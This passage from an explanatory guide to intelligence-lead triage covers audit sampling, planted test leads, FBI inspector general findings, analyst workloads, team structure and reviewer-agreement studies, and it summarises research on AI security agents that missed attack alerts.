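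The analysts then have to weight what they find, because each audited lead stands for about six leads in the doubtful group and 32 in the larger one. A simple count would underestimate the misses in the larger group. The analysts should also keep sampling that group even if it looks safe, since they would otherwise no longer have evidence that it is.

A supervisor can estimate how many real leads the filter misses faster by planting known ones than by checking discarded leads at random. The supervisor takes old leads that proved true, changes the names and dates, and adds them to the queue. If the supervisor plants five a day for 20 days and the filter discards 12 of the 100, it misses about 12% of such leads, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 20%. Random checks would take about 100 days to give a similarly narrow range. Software can remove the planted leads that pass the filter, so the test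 takes almost none of the analysts' time. The supervisor can also leave them in to test the analysts, which adds four or five checks a day.

Planted leads resemble cases the team has already recognised, so a filter may catch 88% of them and still discard every lead about a new kind of plot. If the supervisor uses a chatbot to rewrite the old leads, the filter may also respond to the chatbot's style. Planted leads can also do harm if an analyst phones a real person or alerts another agency. Someone with the list of planted leads has to be on duty to stop that, and the leads should never name real people.

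Later events can reveal misses that planted leads didn't cover. After an attack, an arrest or another agency's case, the team searches its closed leads for the people and places involved. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, which audited the FBI's closed assessments, found at least six attacks in the United States by people whom the FBI had previously assessed or investigated. The FBI closed its assessment of Esteban Santiago about five weeks before he attacked Fort Lauderdale airport in January 2017. It closed its case on Omar Mateen 27 months before he attacked a nightclub in Orlando. People can also become dangerous after an analyst has correctly closed a lead, and an audit a week after the closure wouldn't detect that.

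Analysts can't calculate a miss rate from the six attacks, because nobody knows how many similar closed cases were not followed by an attack. The FBI's 2017 review of closed assessments couldn't produce a reliable miss rate either. Headquarters managers had to re-examine at least 10% of the assessments, excluding any that field offices had already marked as deficient, but they could choose which ones. One manager told the auditors that he picked "easy" and "less complex" ones. Another found problems at one office, enlarged the sample and found more. Selecting assessments at random would have avoided the bias towards easy cases and taken less effort than choosing them.

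Audits of leads about people also raise privacy concerns. The FBI's New York office repeated its database searches on everyone in its closed assessments and reopened a small percentage. FBI lawyers advised that agents can't automatically repeat such searches after closing an adequate assessment. The Department of Justice's inspector general recommended that the FBI decide whether all its offices should revisit closed subjects. Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that the inspector general focused on getting closed assessments reopened, even though people may attract the FBI's attention through protected speech and association. The inspector general still listed the recommendation as open on 31 August 2025. An auditor who only rereads the file intrudes much less, but can't find out what the person has done since.

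### A day from intake to audit

The twelve analysts each spend six hours on checks, 4,320 minutes in all. If they work eight-hour days, they have another 1,440 minutes for everything else. Suppose nine of the day's 117 flagged leads repeat other false ones, leaving 108 cases to check. The minutes below are the analysts' time. Apart from the 20-minute checks, they are guesses that a real team should replace with its own measurements.

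| Step | Minutes | Who decides | What they record | In a surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 60 | Software applies the entry rules and the filter, and a duty analyst reads possible emergencies | Arrival time, original text, filter version and score | Keep the emergency route open and cap clusters of similar leads |
| Merging | 60 | Software proposes matches and an analyst accepts or rejects them | Links between reports and their likely origins | Merge before grading, because floods often repeat themselves |
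| Grading | 324 | The analyst who will check the case | Both grades and how the sender knows | Grade only cases the team may reach |
| Ranking | 30 | Software calculates the scores and the shift leader can change the order | Chance, harm, minutes and any change | Raise the cut-off and write down the new one |
| Checking | 2,160 | The same analyst | Every search, including those that found nothing | Do only the quick first step of long checks |
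| Decision | 432 | The same analyst, with a second person for serious closures | The decision, the reason and what would reopen the case | Label unread leads "not checked", never "closed" |
| Audit | 1,980 | An analyst who hasn't seen the lead | The result and how the lead entered the sample | Draw the sample now and check it later |

The checks and the audit take 4,140 minutes. Merging the repeats leaves 180 minutes of checking time for checks that overrun. The other five steps take 906 minutes, leaving each analyst about 45 minutes for handovers, meetings and breaks. If all the checks are right, the team finds 18 real leads.

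On a surge day, when the 2,000 extra false leads from the earlier example arrive and 517 pass the filter, the team would find about four real leads instead of seven or eight if it kept all 99 audit checks and chose the leads for its remaining checks at random. But the audit is still needed then, because the filter is most likely to fail on new kinds of leads. The team can draw the audit sample that day and check it later, which keeps the sample random. The main drawback is the delay, since a warning in the sample may expire before anyone checks it. The supervisor can keep planting leads throughout the surge, because the software does most of the work.

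Managers should write the surge rules in advance, including who declares a surge and when it ends. For example, a surge could start when there are more than 216 cases and end after two days below that number. The postponed audit also needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Otherwise it could be neglected, like the flawed FBI assessments that field offices left untouched for 18 months.

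AI agents don't seem to require stronger evidence to close a lead than to pass it on unless someone builds in that rule. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, using 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to a person, but they missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts.

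The agents ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before passing it on, but four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records for the alerts they dismissed. The agents also treated empty results as a sign that an alert was harmless. When the searches found nothing, four of the approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Analysts can make the same mistake by writing "no evidence found" after looking in the wrong place, so the record should list where they looked.

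### A completed lead record

The next table finishes the warehouse example. The inspection result is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stolen explosives are in Unit 4 |
| Reports | Dock informant, forum post, web tip, delivery driver (originals attached) |
| Origins | Two: the informant and the driver. The post and the tip probably trace back to the informant |
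| Use of AI | Someone wrote the web tip with a chatbot. "Forty crates" appears nowhere else |
| Grades | Informant B3, web tip F6 on arrival, driver F3 |
| Conflict | The informant reports explosives on Sunday and the driver reports crates marked as fireworks on Thursday |
| Score | 5% × 400 points ÷ 20 minutes = 1.0 |
| Check, 10:40–11:00 | The council's licence register has no fireworks licence for Unit 4. The analyst also searched the quarry's theft report for the tenant's name and found nothing |
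| Still unknown | What the crates contain |
| Chance after the check | 10% for stolen explosives, and much higher for unlicensed fireworks |
| Decision, 11:10 | Ask the explosives inspectors to visit today, because either explanation would be dangerous |
| Decided by | The analyst. Closing the case would have required a second person |
| Reopen if | A witness saw inside the crates, or the quarry case produces a suspect with a link to the tenant |
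| Result, 16:30 | Inspectors found unlicensed fireworks and no stolen explosives. The claim was false, but the lead was useful |

Analysts should add to a record like this without overwriting it. If someone later changes the 5% to 60%, an investigator needs to see both figures and the time of the change, or the original choice will look careless in hindsight. Tsegai and colleagues built a similar log where AI agents can add evidence and objections but can't delete earlier entries.

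The 1,883 discarded leads don't justify this much writing. For each one, software can save the original text, the filter's version and score, and the label "not checked". That is enough for an auditor to draw a sample or for an analyst to find the lead again.

### One analyst or separate teams

In the worked day, one analyst grades, checks and decides each case. The alternative is to give each step to a separate team. Many computer security centres work roughly this way, with front-line analysts who close alerts or pass them to more senior staff. No public experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements for intelligence leads, so the choice depends on indirect evidence.

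An analyst who follows a lead from start to finish knows what the sender said and doesn't need to reread the file. If different people graded, checked and decided the 108 cases, each case would change hands twice. At three minutes of rereading per handoff, the team would lose 648 minutes, enough for 32 checks. An analyst who sees how cases end can also learn which early signs were misleading. Specialists get faster at their own step and can handle difficult material, such as satellite images, better than a generalist. But someone who only grades leads may never find out whether the grades were accurate.

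Leaving a case with one person has a drawback, because people tend to defend their first impression. AI agents have a similar weakness. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct decisions wrong. Another agent, which wrote its own checking questions, corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 correct decisions wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the decision without sharing the planner's reasoning, and a fourth decides between them, requiring stronger evidence for a dismissal. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and the fourth agent corrected 31 wrong proposals without overturning a correct one. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to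 14.0% for the other approaches, but 18% of all alerts were part of the attack.

These results probably overstate AIDA's performance. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests. Human colleagues also differ from copies of one model, so the results may not carry over to them. Still, the results support getting a second opinion from somebody who hasn't read the first person's reasoning.

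Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible. When the Department of Justice OIG asked why flawed FBI assessments had gone untouched, headquarters officials said the field offices were supposed to fix them. The field offices said headquarters hadn't explained what was wrong with some of the assessments, so they had to guess. Each lead therefore needs one named owner at a time, and a handover should count only when the next person accepts it. If the team misses a real lead because it fell below the cut-off, the manager who set the cut-off should be held responsible, not the analyst who never saw the lead.

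The audit is the easiest step to separate from the rest of the workflow, but probably the worst one to give to a permanent team. The 99 checks need five or six analysts, and if the same people did them every day, each would see a real lead about once in 50 days. People miss more targets when targets are this rare. Mixing the audit leads with the flagged ones and sharing them among all twelve analysts can avoid this, because about one check in eleven would then concern a real lead. The software should hide which leads the filter rejected, because analysts in the Microsoft trial caught fewer attacks when they could see that the agent had labeled an email harmless.

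A reasonable compromise is to give each case one owner from grading to decision, require an independent second opinion before anyone closes a serious case, and rotate intake duty so that nobody skims titles all day. Very small teams may have to borrow a second reviewer from another office.

### Measuring whether the workflow works

A manager can judge the workflow by how long decisions take, what share of real leads it finds, and what each real lead costs. These measures need to be considered together because a team can improve any one by making another worse.

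The manager should measure the time to a decision from when a lead arrives, not from when an analyst opens it, and should exclude leads that the filter discards. Discarded leads make up 94% of the queue and are decided in seconds, so the median for all 2,000 leads would stay at a few seconds even if every flagged lead waited a week. The manager should report emergencies separately and look at the slowest 5% of cases as well as the median.

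The manager should report recall as an estimate with a range, such as "90%, probably between 76% and 98%". Results from planted leads belong on a separate line because they measure recall only for familiar kinds of lead. If analysts sometimes reject real leads during a check, the whole workflow's recall is lower than the filter's. With a filter recall of 90% and the 16% miss rate from the visual search experiments, the workflow's recall would be about 76%.

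At $60 an hour, the twelve analysts cost $5,760 a day, or $320 for each of the 18 real leads. The checks on flagged cases cost $120 per real lead found, while the audit costs about $19,000 per real lead found. Audits are an expensive way to find leads, but the manager needs them to know the recall. In the earlier example, where missing a real lead cost $200,000, paying $19,000 to find one would be worth it.

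Cost alone is a misleading measure of a filter. A stricter filter that passed only 14 of the 20 real leads and 1% of the false ones would leave the team with 34 checks and cut the cost per real lead from $120 to about $50, but it would also miss four more real leads every day.

None of these figures measures how well the analysts reasoned, so managers may also want reviewers to rate their written work. The standard for US intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe their sources, explain uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue clearly, among other things. Reviewers grade most of these points from "poor" to "excellent".

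Two sets of experiments suggest that a single reviewer applies the standards too inconsistently to be relied on. In Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, 41 postgraduate students had half an hour to study the criteria, then rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students per report. Their agreement was 0.294 on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (complete consistency). In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes rating a practice report in small groups and agreeing on the result. Agreement rose to 0.612, and the ratings matched those of experienced evaluators more closely.

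The practice session probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The researchers chose reports for the second experiment because students had disagreed about them most in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat by chance. The samples were also small, and the 95% ranges for both figures include zero. Even after practice, reviewers disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its argument was clear, all of which matter a great deal in triage.

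Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) got firmer numbers from a larger experiment, reported in *Better Together*. They gave 15 people with experience of marking essays two hours of training, then had each rate the same 64 reports over four days.

| Reviewers whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

When the researchers dropped the criterion on visual information, agreement among three reviewers rose to 0.759, almost as much as if they had doubled the number of reviewers. A report could also earn marks for having the right headings, which a chatbot can easily supply, even if its reasoning was weak. Some reviewers complained of this "box-ticking".

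The reviewers were graduate students and graduates, not intelligence officers, and real reports are harder to judge. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers. A triage team can't do that for every case, but three people could each rate the same ten randomly chosen records a week, starting with a practice record that they discuss. They would probably agree more often on specific questions, such as whether the record names the original source, than on whether the sourcing was "good". Neither set of experiments tested whether highly rated reports reach more accurate conclusions, so the team should compare its ratings with the results of checks and with later events.
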